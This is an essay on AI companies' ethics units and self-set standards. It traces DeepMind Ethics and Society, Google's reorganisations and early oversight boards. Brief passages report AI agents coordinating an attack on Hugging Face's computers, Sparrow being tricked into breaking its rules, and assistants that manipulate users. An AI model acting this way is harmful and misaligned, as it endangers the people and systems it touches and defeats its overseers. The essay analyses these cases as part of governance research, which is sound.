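# Ethics research units in AI companies and the adequacy of industry-set standards

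## What ethics units in AI companies do, and what it means for a company to set its own standards

Ethics units are the teams, offices and boards that AI companies set up to study or govern the social effects of their own products. These units and written statements of AI principles both multiplied in the second half of the 2010s. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, 2 of them from 2014 and 16 from 2018. A separate count in 2019 found 84 such documents worldwide. Green connects the growth to the "techlash", a wave of public anger at technology companies after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook users' data for political advertising. By 2021, Microsoft, Google, Facebook, the Google-owned AI laboratory DeepMind and the police-equipment maker Axon all had ethics teams or advisory boards.

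Most of these bodies work under rules that their own employer wrote and can usually rewrite. It is therefore important to know when such rules are enough to protect people outside the company, and when somebody else has to write or enforce them.

### Four kinds of body

Names are a poor guide to what these bodies do. It helps more to ask what each of them has the power to do.

An ethics research unit studies the social and ethical effects of its employer's technology and publishes what it learns. The best-known is DeepMind Ethics and Society. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) gives its aims as helping technologists put ethics into practice and helping society anticipate the effects of AI, neither of which involves power over products. A newer example is the Anthropic Institute, which the developer of the Claude models opened in March 2026. Its engineers,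 economists and social scientists report on AI's effects on jobs, security and the legal system. Their findings are supposed to "inform" how the company acts, which leaves decisions to management.

A review office checks particular products or contracts against company rules before they are launched or signed. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme reviews systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the programme handled more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, while nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through a broader review before release. These counts do not show how many launches the reviewers changed or blocked. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google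 DeepMind that approves model releases. This power is more explicit and presumably includes the power to refuse a release, but the forum is still part of the company whose launches it judges.

An advisory board is made up of outsiders who comment on a company's conduct but cannot bind it. When OpenAI formed a council of experts on well-being in October 2025, it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. They feared emotional dependency and expected minors to get past the age checks. OpenAI shelved the feature in March, after staff and investors had also objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI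 shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how much the council influenced that decision.

A safety team tests models and builds safeguards. Its members ask, for instance, whether a criminal could use a model to break into computers, or whether people can keep the model under control. DeepMind (2017) listed its technical safety team separately from Ethics and Society in a year-end review. One of Google's safety teams, which attacks the company's own models to find failures, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. This work can make a product less dangerous before anyone outside the company sees it, though people outside the team usually decide whether to release it.

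In practice, companies mix these functions. Anthropic placed its Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models, inside its research institute. Google's "AGI Futures Council" only makes recommendations, as an advisory board would, but its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that everyday responsible AI work had become more professional, but organisational support was still uneven.

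### Company-set standards, independent standards and ethics washing

A company-set standard is a rule, principle or threshold that a company writes for itself and can change on its own. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is an example. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite it in the year to mid-2026, and the company plans to update it regularly.

An independent standard is a rule written or enforced by a body that the regulated company neither controls nor pays at its own discretion. Discretion over payment matters because a company that hires an evaluator can stop hiring it after a bad result. Outside testing alone does not make a standard independent. Google obtained assessments of its Gemini 3 model from outside evaluators such as Apollo Research, but Google had written the danger thresholds in its safety framework and decided that the model was safe to deploy.

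Ethics washing means using ethical language or ethics bodies to gain reputation or ward off regulation without accepting real limits. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, similarly contrasts ethics as a "reputational asset" with ethics as a "binding constraint". By this definition, a company can employ people who care a great deal about harm and still be ethics washing if none of their findings can stop a launch. A company is not ethics washing if it gets good press for an ethics board that can halt a product.

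Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, used the term early and credited it to the internet-law scholar Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner criticised governments as much as companies. Wagner argued that policymakers who could not agree on a law found ethics an easy substitute, and so "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation'". The European Commission was then planning to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented, since nobody can go to court over a breach of a guideline.

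The phrase reached a wider public in April 2019, when Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the 52-member expert group that wrote those guidelines, attacked them in an op-ed as "ethics washing made in Europe". According to Green, only four members of the group were ethicists. Metzinger's task was to draft "red lines", uses of AI that should be off limits, but industry representatives who wanted a "positive vision" removed them. In the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but concedes that they were the best in the world on the subject. Later that month, in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), Metzinger extended the charge to company funding in universities.

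This is the account of one participant, who had lost the argument. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not adopt, backed it in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Pressure also came from academics as well as industry. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if passages on the long-term risks of AI stayed in. Floridi (2019) divided the abuses of ethics more finely, listing "bluewashing" and "lobbying" separately. That distinction is useful because a company may want to polish its reputation without trying to hold off a law, or the reverse.

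In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the talk of "ethical AI" there as aligned with a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Green reports that some readers thought this unfair to the many scholars and activists who used the language of ethics to expose harm. Others, such as the internet scholar Safiya Noble, endorsed Ochigame's description. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, a paper from the same month, Bietti (2020) accepted that shallow corporate ethics was on the rise but worried about the reaction to it. A later version defined "ethics bashing" as the habit of trivialising ethics and moral philosophy altogether. Bietti argues that moral philosophy does not require self-regulation and is one of the tools for judging whether self-regulation is any good.

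### The case for self-regulation and the case against it

One argument for letting companies set their own standards is that they have information outsiders lack. Anthropic says its institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and this is plainly true of unreleased models and internal test results. An outside regulator would have to ask for such material and then hire people who could understand it. Companies can also move faster than legislatures. Microsoft started a programme in 2025 to give its engineers early guidance on new capabilities, such as agents that operate a computer, before any formal policy covered them. Companies also sometimes hold back products that fall short of their own standards. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, as reported in CBS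 News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

Critics object that the people who judge a launch work for the firm that profits from it. Green cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley in which ethics staff recognised that "market success trumps ethics". A senior researcher in that study explained that colleagues would bypass an ethics process they saw as a pointless roadblock "because they do not have to". Companies also face no penalty for overriding their own ethics processes. Green wrote in 2021 that company ethics boards and principles lacked the authority to veto projects, and although Google's release forum now looks like an exception, a company that overrides its own forum owes no fine. Companies can also revise their own standards. Google updated its AI Principles in 2025. In a statement for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft says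 that its own Office of Responsible AI defines "restricted uses" of AI and updates them periodically. Microsoft also promises there to pause development if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, but Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient. Supporters praise how quickly companies can tighten their rules, but the same freedom lets companies loosen them just as quickly, which is what critics fear.

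### An illustrative launch decision

Some invented numbers make the conflict of interest easier to see. They are illustrative and describe no actual product.

Suppose a firm can earn 100 by launching a product early, but the early launch causes expected harm of 150 (the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood). The firm bears 30 of this harm through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the remaining 120. If the firm's earnings are the only benefit, the launch leaves everyone taken together worse off by 50 (100 − 150 = −50). But the firm itself gains 70 (100 − 30 = 70), so it will launch if it looks only at its own accounts.

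Suppose the firm has an excellent ethics research unit. Its executives had guessed that the harm was 50, and the unit correctly shows that it is 150. Because the firm bears a fifth of any harm, its expected gain drops from 90 to 70, and it still launches. The firm would lose money only if the harm exceeded 500, while society as a whole starts to lose at 100. When the harm is between 100 and 500, accurate research doesn't change the firm's bad decision.

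One way to change the decision is to raise the firm's share of the harm. Once the firm bears more than two-thirds of the 150, launching costs it more than the 100 it earns. Courts can raise that share by awarding damages, and publication can raise it somewhat if customers read the findings and leave. The other way is a binding rule, since a rule that executives can waive without penalty leaves the firm's gain of 70 intact. If an inspector catches half of all breaches, a fine above 140 makes the expected penalty larger than that gain.

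In-house research can still bring a large benefit, even when the unit has no power. Suppose the unit invents a safeguard that costs 15 and removes 100 of the harm. The firm adopts it because it saves 20 on its own share, and the total for everyone goes from −50 to +35. If the same safeguard costs 40, the firm turns it down because it will pay only up to its own share of the harm, even though adopting the safeguard would still raise the total from −50 to +10.

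The problem is worse if a rival will launch an identical product when the firm holds back. The firm then loses the 70 it would have earned, the rival earns it instead, and the public suffers the same harm. Even executives who cared about all of that harm could not prevent it by refusing to launch. The economists Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) discuss this as the "replacement effect", the idea that if one supplier refuses to make an immoral trade, "someone else will". If the rival is only 80 percent likely to launch, holding back improves the expected total by 10 but still costs the firm 70. A rule that binds both firms, which no company can write alone, would raise the total from −50 to zero without putting either at a disadvantage to the other.

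The replacement effect is also a convenient excuse. Dewatripont and Tirole point out that arms sellers, bribe-payers and banks selling toxic products all use it. The argument holds only if the rival would launch about as soon and with a product about as harmful, and a firm that wants to launch has a motive to believe this. The firm's share of the harm will also not always be as low as a fifth. A company that expects to take most of the blame for a disaster has a selfish reason to wait, which may be part of why firms sometimes do.

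### Five questions to ask of each case

Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously, among them outside oversight, transparent decisions, a stable list of standards and a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law. They are sensible, but none of them asks directly who may halt a launch or what a violation costs, and in the example above those are the facts that decide the outcome. Five questions cover the ground:

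1. Who wrote the standard? The author might be the company alone, a group of companies, or a body such as a legislature that none of them controls.
2. Who can change it? A promise that management can edit on its own is weaker than the same words in a contract or a statute, however strict the words are.
3. Who can stop a product? Many people in a company may be entitled to raise a concern. Far fewer can refuse a launch and have the refusal stick.
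4. Who controls the findings? Research on harm can raise the firm's share of the cost only if it reaches customers, courts or regulators, so the right to publish matters even for a unit with no other power.
5. What follows a breach? Possible answers include a fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract, a resignation, a bad week in the press, and nothing.

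## DeepMind Ethics and Society and the teams that followed it

DeepMind launched its ethics research unit in October 2017. The London laboratory, which Google bought in 2014, was famous for AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the world's best Go players. But its work with Britain's National Health Service had violated rules on patient records, and SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) treated the new unit partly as a response. According to Wired's *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*, DeepMind had been developing the unit for 18 months, which means the work began more than a year before Britain's data regulator published its findings on the health project in July 2017.

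### What DeepMind announced

Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, who wrote the launch post, also ran the unit. Harding had led public policy for Google's European business, and Legassick was a technology consultant. They began with about eight employees and planned to have about 25 within a year. Six outside fellows would advise them without pay. DeepMind's review of the year, *2017* (2017), named five of the fellows: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the climate change specialist Christiana Figueres, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, and James Manyika, who then chaired the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported that the unit also had nine partnerships with other research institutions.

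The fellows were to provide "oversight, feedback, and guidance", according to BrainStation's *DeepMind's New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics*. "Oversight" seems to overstate their role, since Legassick and Harding said only that they would benefit from the fellows' "advice and guidance", and did not explain what would happen if DeepMind ignored it. In the terms of the previous section, the fellows were an advisory board attached to a research unit.

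DeepMind wrote five principles for the unit with the fellows, other academics and civil society. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* lists them as requiring research to be socially beneficial, rigorous and evidence-based, transparent and open, diverse and interdisciplinary, and collaborative and inclusive. TechCentral.ie's *Google’s DeepMind launches ethics unit* reports that openness extended to funding arrangements. The principles are mostly rules for doing good research, so the unit could have followed all five while DeepMind released a harmful product.

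The unit also had six research themes: privacy and fairness, the economic effects of automation, governance and accountability, the management of AI risks, AI's morality and values, and the use of AI on complex global problems. One question BrainStation picked out was what new risks would emerge when AI systems began to interact with each other and with human systems. The question was speculative in 2017, but it anticipated a real problem. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a group of 1,200 OpenAI agents built their own message board in the summer of 2026, and 700 agents then attacked the computers of the AI company Hugging Face together.

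Legassick and Harding never mention reviewing, delaying or cancelling a DeepMind product. According to *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017), a story in The Verge, the unit's researchers would work in parallel with DeepMind's product staff and would not help make the products. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Wired, "We want these systems in production to be our highest collective selves," but the unit had no means of its own to achieve this.

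The launch post also did not set out a procedure for changing the five principles or a consequence for breaking them. The unit's main strength was its plan to publish its research openly, starting in 2018. By contrast, DeepMind would not name the members of its separate internal ethics board.

### What the unit did and what became of it

Much of the unit's early activity took place in public. At a Wired event in 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, joined a session on algorithmic bias and limits on lethal autonomous weapons. The other participants came from Human Rights Watch, the disarmament group Article 36 and the British armed forces. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world*, an undated web page from some time after the launch, adds that the company supported public discussions and citizens' juries on AI ethics with partners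 including the Royal Society and the RSA, a London charity. (A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a question, debate it and make recommendations.)

DeepMind also gave several universities unrestricted grants for work on AI ethics. These grants protect independence by letting the university decide what to study and what to conclude, but a researcher who hopes for renewal still has a reason to be careful about criticizing DeepMind.

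The unit's end is harder to date than its beginning. The undated web page still uses the name Ethics & Society and describes "ethicists and policy researchers" who work closely with DeepMind's AI research team. That sounds less detached than the arrangement The Verge reported in 2017, although working closely with researchers doesn't necessarily give the unit a say over products. The name also appears in an undated DeepMind job advertisement, *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, for a fairly practical but advisory role. The bioethicist would build ethical guidelines for the company's life-science research and give "evidence-based recommendations, primarily to guide our teams".

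In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) credit DeepMind's written principles with influencing how it shared AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. This is the company's own account, and the principles were its Operating Principles, not the five research principles of 2017, so the influence can't simply be credited to the unit. AlphaFold was also a scientific tool that DeepMind gave away, so care over its release cost the company much less than delaying a commercial chatbot would have.

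The launch post names only two of the unit's staff, its own authors, so the others are hard to trace. Harding later led a project on AI and geopolitics at the University of Cambridge. Suleyman left Google and in 2024 joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI business. Fortune (2023) reported that by April 2023 Manyika, one of the fellows, was Google's senior vice president of technology and society and was about to take over Google Research, whose remit included responsible AI. Manyika's case shows that a company can hire its independent advisers, which nothing in the launch post ruled out, though it doesn't prove that the other fellows were lenient toward DeepMind.

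In 2026 Manyika introduced the DeepMind Institute with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders. The institute publishes essays on AGI, including an evaluation of eleven policies for handling economic disruption and an argument for keeping AI systems' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for deception. It looks like a new attempt at the 2017 unit's second aim, to help society anticipate the effects of AI, though this similarity doesn't establish that the institute grew out of the unit.

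### Three papers and the products that came after them

DeepMind's ethics researchers produced serious work. Three of their papers are useful for judging its influence because each dealt with a kind of system that Google later sold or was already preparing to sell. The philosopher Iason Gabriel is an author of all three.

Gabriel wrote the first, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), alone. It asks which of six things an AI system should be aligned with: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if better informed, the person's interests, or moral values. These can conflict. A compulsive gambler may instruct an assistant to place a bet and have a long record of wanting to bet, even though betting is strongly against their interests. Gabriel argues that to deal with such conflicts,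 designers need principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. They don't need to discover the true morality, which people will go on disagreeing about.

Gabriel considers three ways of finding such principles. One is to look for values that many traditions already share, such as human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. The third is to combine people's actual views through something like a vote. In 2023 a DeepMind team that included Gabriel tested the veil in experiments with about 2,500 participants, who chose a principle for an AI assistant in a game about harvesting trees. Participants who did not know whether they would start in a good or a bad position more often chose an assistant that helped the worst-off player. The stakes were much smaller than those for a chatbot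 with hundreds of millions of users, but the experiments showed that ordinary people can take part in the procedure.

The argument is a problem for any AI company that chooses its systems' values by itself, as Google did with its AI Principles. If those values need to come from a fair procedure, such a company has skipped a necessary step.

The second paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, is closer to engineering. A language model learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of existing text. The paper sorts 21 risks from such models into six areas: discrimination and toxic language; leaks of private or dangerous information; misinformation; malicious use; harms from how people interact with conversational systems; and harms to jobs, access and the environment. The fifth area holds up especially well. Weidinger and colleagues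 warned that people would treat a fluent system as though it were human, and so might trust it too much or tell it private information. DeepMind published the paper in December 2021 alongside Gopher, its own large language model.

This paper has the most traceable effect of the three. In 2022 DeepMind researchers built Sparrow, a chatbot meant to follow explicit rules, which they developed by considering harms from the 2021 list. For example, Sparrow was not to claim a human identity or build a relationship with the user. The researchers asked people to provoke the chatbot into breaking a particular rule, trained a second model on the results to detect violations, and used that model to train Sparrow to avoid them. People who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule still succeeded 8 percent of the time, roughly a third as often as with the model the researchers started from. The researchers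 had thus turned a list of harms into training targets within about a year. But Sparrow was a research prototype, and Google's first public chatbot of this kind was Bard, which it launched in March 2023 and later renamed Gemini.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, runs to more than 200 pages and has dozens of authors, some of them from universities. It covers AI agents that plan and carry out actions for a user through ordinary language. The authors argue that people usually think of alignment as a relation between a system and its user, which leaves out the developer and society. For example, an assistant might harm other people by spreading lies for its user. It might also put its developer's interests ahead of the user's, perhaps by encouraging an emotional attachment that keeps the user coming back. The paper also discusses manipulation,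 privacy, and what happens when many assistants interact.

Google was soon selling systems of this type. In March 2025 a Google product newsletter published an interview with Gabriel, *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (Google Workspace, 2025). The introduction listed recent Google products that can act on a user's behalf, including Agentspace and Deep Research. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis).

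It is unclear from the public record whether any of these papers changed a product that Google sells. Convincing evidence would be a document in which Google cited the research as a reason for altering, delaying or dropping a feature. The Sparrow rules come close, but they applied to a prototype. In slides about responsible AI, Google DeepMind (2024) cited the papers on language models and assistants as examples of "effective foresight", which is a claim about anticipating risks and doesn't identify a decision. The papers could easily have influenced products through meetings and training guidelines without leaving a public record, and it would be surprising if nobody working on Gemini had read them, but outsiders can't verify that kind of influence.

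### Does in-house philosophy mainly serve the company?

Elettra Bietti defends moral philosophy, but her argument is uncomfortable for philosophers who work at AI companies. Bietti distinguishes the intrinsic value of moral inquiry, as an honest attempt to work out what is right, from its usefulness for other purposes. Bietti argues that philosophy commissioned and housed by a company is valuable mainly in the second way, and that the company is the beneficiary.

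This can happen even if everyone involved is sincere. The company chooses whom to hire and which projects to fund, and it will naturally find some questions more useful than others. It has more use for asking how to make a chatbot less manipulative, which can improve the product, than for asking whether to sell the chatbot at all, which might end it. A philosopher may spend years doing excellent work on the first type of question and never get to the second. Meanwhile, the company can point to its philosophers whenever somebody asks whether it takes ethics seriously.

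H. Mustafa Akyol argues in *Thinkers Into Hinkers?* (The Philosopher, 2026) that philosophy's essential contribution is to challenge an institution's objectives, and that ethical audits and compliance procedures can't do this. The "hinkers" of the title are people whom an institution has trained to carry out an existing framework without questioning whether it is legitimate.

The DeepMind papers are decent evidence that in-house philosophy does not serve only the employer. They describe harms that could embarrass Google, and do so specifically enough for critics to use. Weidinger and colleagues published a detailed list of what could go wrong with language models more than a year before Google had a chatbot on the market. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues named the case in which an assistant serves its developer against its user. Google paid for work that serves the public, since a regulator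 or a plaintiff's lawyer could compare Gemini with either paper point by point.

Other features of the papers fit Bietti's argument better. The 2024 paper mostly assumes that companies will build advanced assistants, and discusses how they can do so well. Its recommendations are for developers and policymakers, but no one at Google has to follow them. Google also benefited somewhat from the work, as the slides and the product newsletter show. The interview with Gabriel was interesting, but it appeared beside a list of things to buy.

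Bietti seems to be right about how companies use this research, but less right if the claim is that the research is therefore empty. As the invented launch decision suggests, the research will probably stop influencing a firm when a safeguard would cost more than it saves. Training a chatbot not to claim to be human is cheap, so a paper that recommends it has a good chance of success. The firm will probably listen respectfully to a recommendation to make the chatbot less absorbing but do little about it, since the change could cost it users and revenue. Any remaining public benefit also depends on Google letting its researchers publish unwelcome findings, which it has not always been willing to do.

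### From the model builders to the lobbying division

DeepMind still had some independence from Google when it set up the unit in 2017, but it has since lost most of it. In February 2023 Alphabet announced that it would count DeepMind among its corporate costs rather than its "Other Bets", the category for side ventures with less immediate impact. In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.

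Google's responsibility teams then moved several times. In January 2024 the company was restructuring Responsible Innovation, a small team that checked internal projects against Google's AI Principles and had just lost its leader. The team was part of a compliance office in the global affairs division, according to the Wired story *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A Google spokesperson told Wired that the team's work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

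In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams in Google Research, which Manyika had taken over a year before, into Google DeepMind. Google explained in *Building for our AI future* that this would put the teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety team, where it was investing more in testing. Google promised that the changes would bring "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level".

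The case for this move was sensible, since people who study harms need to know what the engineers are building, preferably while it can still be changed. But the move was also risky because the managers who needed to release models quickly would now have the responsibility teams in their organisation.

Two years later Google moved a large group the other way. At the start of August 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and reports to Pichai. In his farewell message, Hassabis called DeepMind "the AI engine room of Google". Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously to Fortune (2026), said that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing independence. One of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing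 the trend."

Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen an internal email, reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Google scheduled the move for early September as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Besides writing papers, the team tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on their users.

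Members of the team told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises Woo's report. They feared that with less access to the developers' work, they might not know which research questions to ask and might miss threats. Some asked to transfer to research teams that would stay in DeepMind, but Google refused.

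Google denied that the 2026 change would affect its safety programmes. It told the Journal that many teams across the company work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Google had justified the 2024 move as bringing responsibility staff closer to the models. Both can be good reasons, but neither is a reason to think the staff will be freer to deliver bad news.

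The accounts of the move in Blueprint for Free Speech and Shopifreaks don't show that the 90 people are descendants of DeepMind Ethics and Society. Neither account mentions the 2017 unit or connects the team with the staff who arrived from Google Research in 2024. The team's subject matter overlaps with that of the 2021 and 2024 papers, which also dealt with how chatbots affect their users. But its weapons-related testing is unlike anything in the 2017 launch post, and a company of Google's size can easily set up two teams with similar interests.

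The staff's worry about independence is reasonable regardless of the team's origins. Global affairs has the job of persuading governments that Google's products and plans are acceptable. If a test shows that a Gemini model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon, the testers' own division now has a reason to want that finding softened or kept quiet. But DeepMind was not neutral either, since it builds Gemini and competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. Global affairs at least does not have to meet model launch dates, and Google had also placed its earlier review office there, which did not by itself make the reviews worthless.

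The loss of access seems like the bigger danger. Testers who learn about a new capability a month before launch can ask for changes, but after the announcement they can only report on it. The accounts of the move don't mention any change to who approves a Gemini release, or any public commitment from Google about how early the relocated team will see new models. The team's managers could settle this with a short written guarantee of access, although Google could withdraw that too.

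## Attempts to put outsiders over DeepMind and Google

Between 2014 and 2019, people at DeepMind and Google made four attempts to give outsiders a formal role in supervising their AI work. They planned an ethics board, negotiated over a partly independent governing board, set up a review panel for DeepMind's health business, and appointed an advisory council for Google as a whole. Only the health panel did much reviewing, and it lasted about two and a half years.

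### The ethics board in the 2014 sale

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, Google agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board.

The board met once, at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in August 2015, according to *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, March 2026), a history of DeepMind written with close access to Demis Hassabis. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, attended the meeting. Four months later he helped found OpenAI, which became one of DeepMind's main competitors. Anyone who understood AI well enough to supervise DeepMind in 2015 was fairly likely to have their own plans for the technology.

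Google kept the board's membership secret. Shead (2019) wrote in *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council, But The Mysterious AI Ethics Board* that the board was still "shrouded in mystery" in March 2019. The public also did not learn whether its members could see unreleased research or block its use. A secret board can still be useful if it has a veto, but one that meets once in five years can't follow a laboratory's work closely enough to know when to use it.

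### Project Mario

From 2016 to 2019, DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google over a plan, known as Project Mario, to change who controlled the company. Mallaby describes a proposed board of nine members, with three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent.

If such a board decided by simple majority, a motion would need five votes to pass. When the DeepMind and Alphabet members disagreed, either side would need two of the three independents to win, so Alphabet could not overrule DeepMind by itself. But the six insiders could outvote the independents whenever they agreed, so the board would have protected DeepMind from Alphabet better than it protected the public from both companies.

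The negotiators considered different legal forms for the new DeepMind, including making it an Alphabet company. Google had reorganised in 2015 under a holding company, Alphabet, which also owned several smaller businesses. DeepMind would have left Google and had its own chief executive and board. But Alphabet would still have owned its shares, and an owner can normally replace the directors.

Becoming a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that many charities use, would have separated DeepMind further from Alphabet. Such a company has no shares, so it has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails, and the members usually choose the directors. The company can earn money, but its constitution normally requires it to spend that money on its stated purposes. Alphabet could have continued to fund DeepMind and license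 its inventions under a contract, but it could not have sold DeepMind or overruled the board as its owner.

Google's reasons for refusing were probably mostly commercial. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and a Google company forgave about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. Google was also building AI into most of its products, so it would have been funding a crucial supplier that was free to refuse its requests. The founders thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. That gave Alphabet little reason to finance an independent DeepMind, though it is a good reason for the public to want one.

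Alphabet called off the negotiations in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. DeepMind's leaders had also suggested a partial spin-out. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. After about five years of talks, Google's managers had more control over the review than any of the proposals would have given them.

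### The Royal Free case

DeepMind's health business gave outsiders far more to examine, partly because it got into trouble early. In July 2015 doctors at the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, approached DeepMind about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that has few early symptoms and can be fatal. DeepMind built them a phone app called Streams, which alerted doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests suggested the condition. The app used a standard National Health Service formula to generate the alerts and did not use AI.

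In October and November 2015, the Royal Free sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients to test Streams. Acute kidney injury affects less than a fifth of people admitted to hospital, so most of these records presumably belonged to patients who had never had it. New Scientist criticised the arrangement in April 2016, and that November the hospital and DeepMind replaced their contract with a more detailed one.

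On 3 July 2017 Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. In its announcement, *Royal Free* (2017), the regulator said the hospital had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in a test. *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the shortcomings covered at least four of the Act's principles.

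The ruling was formally against the hospital. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The regulator treated the Royal Free as the controller and DeepMind as its processor, so the hospital was legally responsible. The regulator asked the trust to sign an undertaking to put things right and did not fine it. A fine would have required a breach likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", which A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) notes would have been hard to show here.

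DeepMind admitted fault rather than relying on its legal position. It said that in its hurry it had underestimated the rules on patient data and people's fears about a big technology company working in health. "We got that wrong and we need to do better," it wrote.

### The Independent Review Panel for DeepMind Health

DeepMind announced a panel of outside reviewers in February 2016, two months before New Scientist's story. Mustafa Suleyman wanted people who would "yell at us", and he chose nine members who had not worked with him before. They included Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament who became chair; Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet; and Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist.

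The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) set out its terms in its first annual report. Members worked unpaid and signed no confidentiality agreement. They could speak to the press at any time and hire any expert without asking DeepMind. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for experts and a secretariat, and paid the difference when they spent £59,315 in the first year. Their one obligation was to publish a report every year. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should do the same.

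The panel had no power to stop a product or a contract, but it controlled its own findings, unlike the 2014 board and the 2017 ethics unit.

The panel used that control to check claims that DeepMind could otherwise have made without verification. It had a security firm, First Base, inspect DeepMind's data centre and software. First Base found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published the results in full. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, Huppert recalls asking Microsoft's health business whether it would allow the same thing. It replied that it did not need to, because it knew its system was secure.

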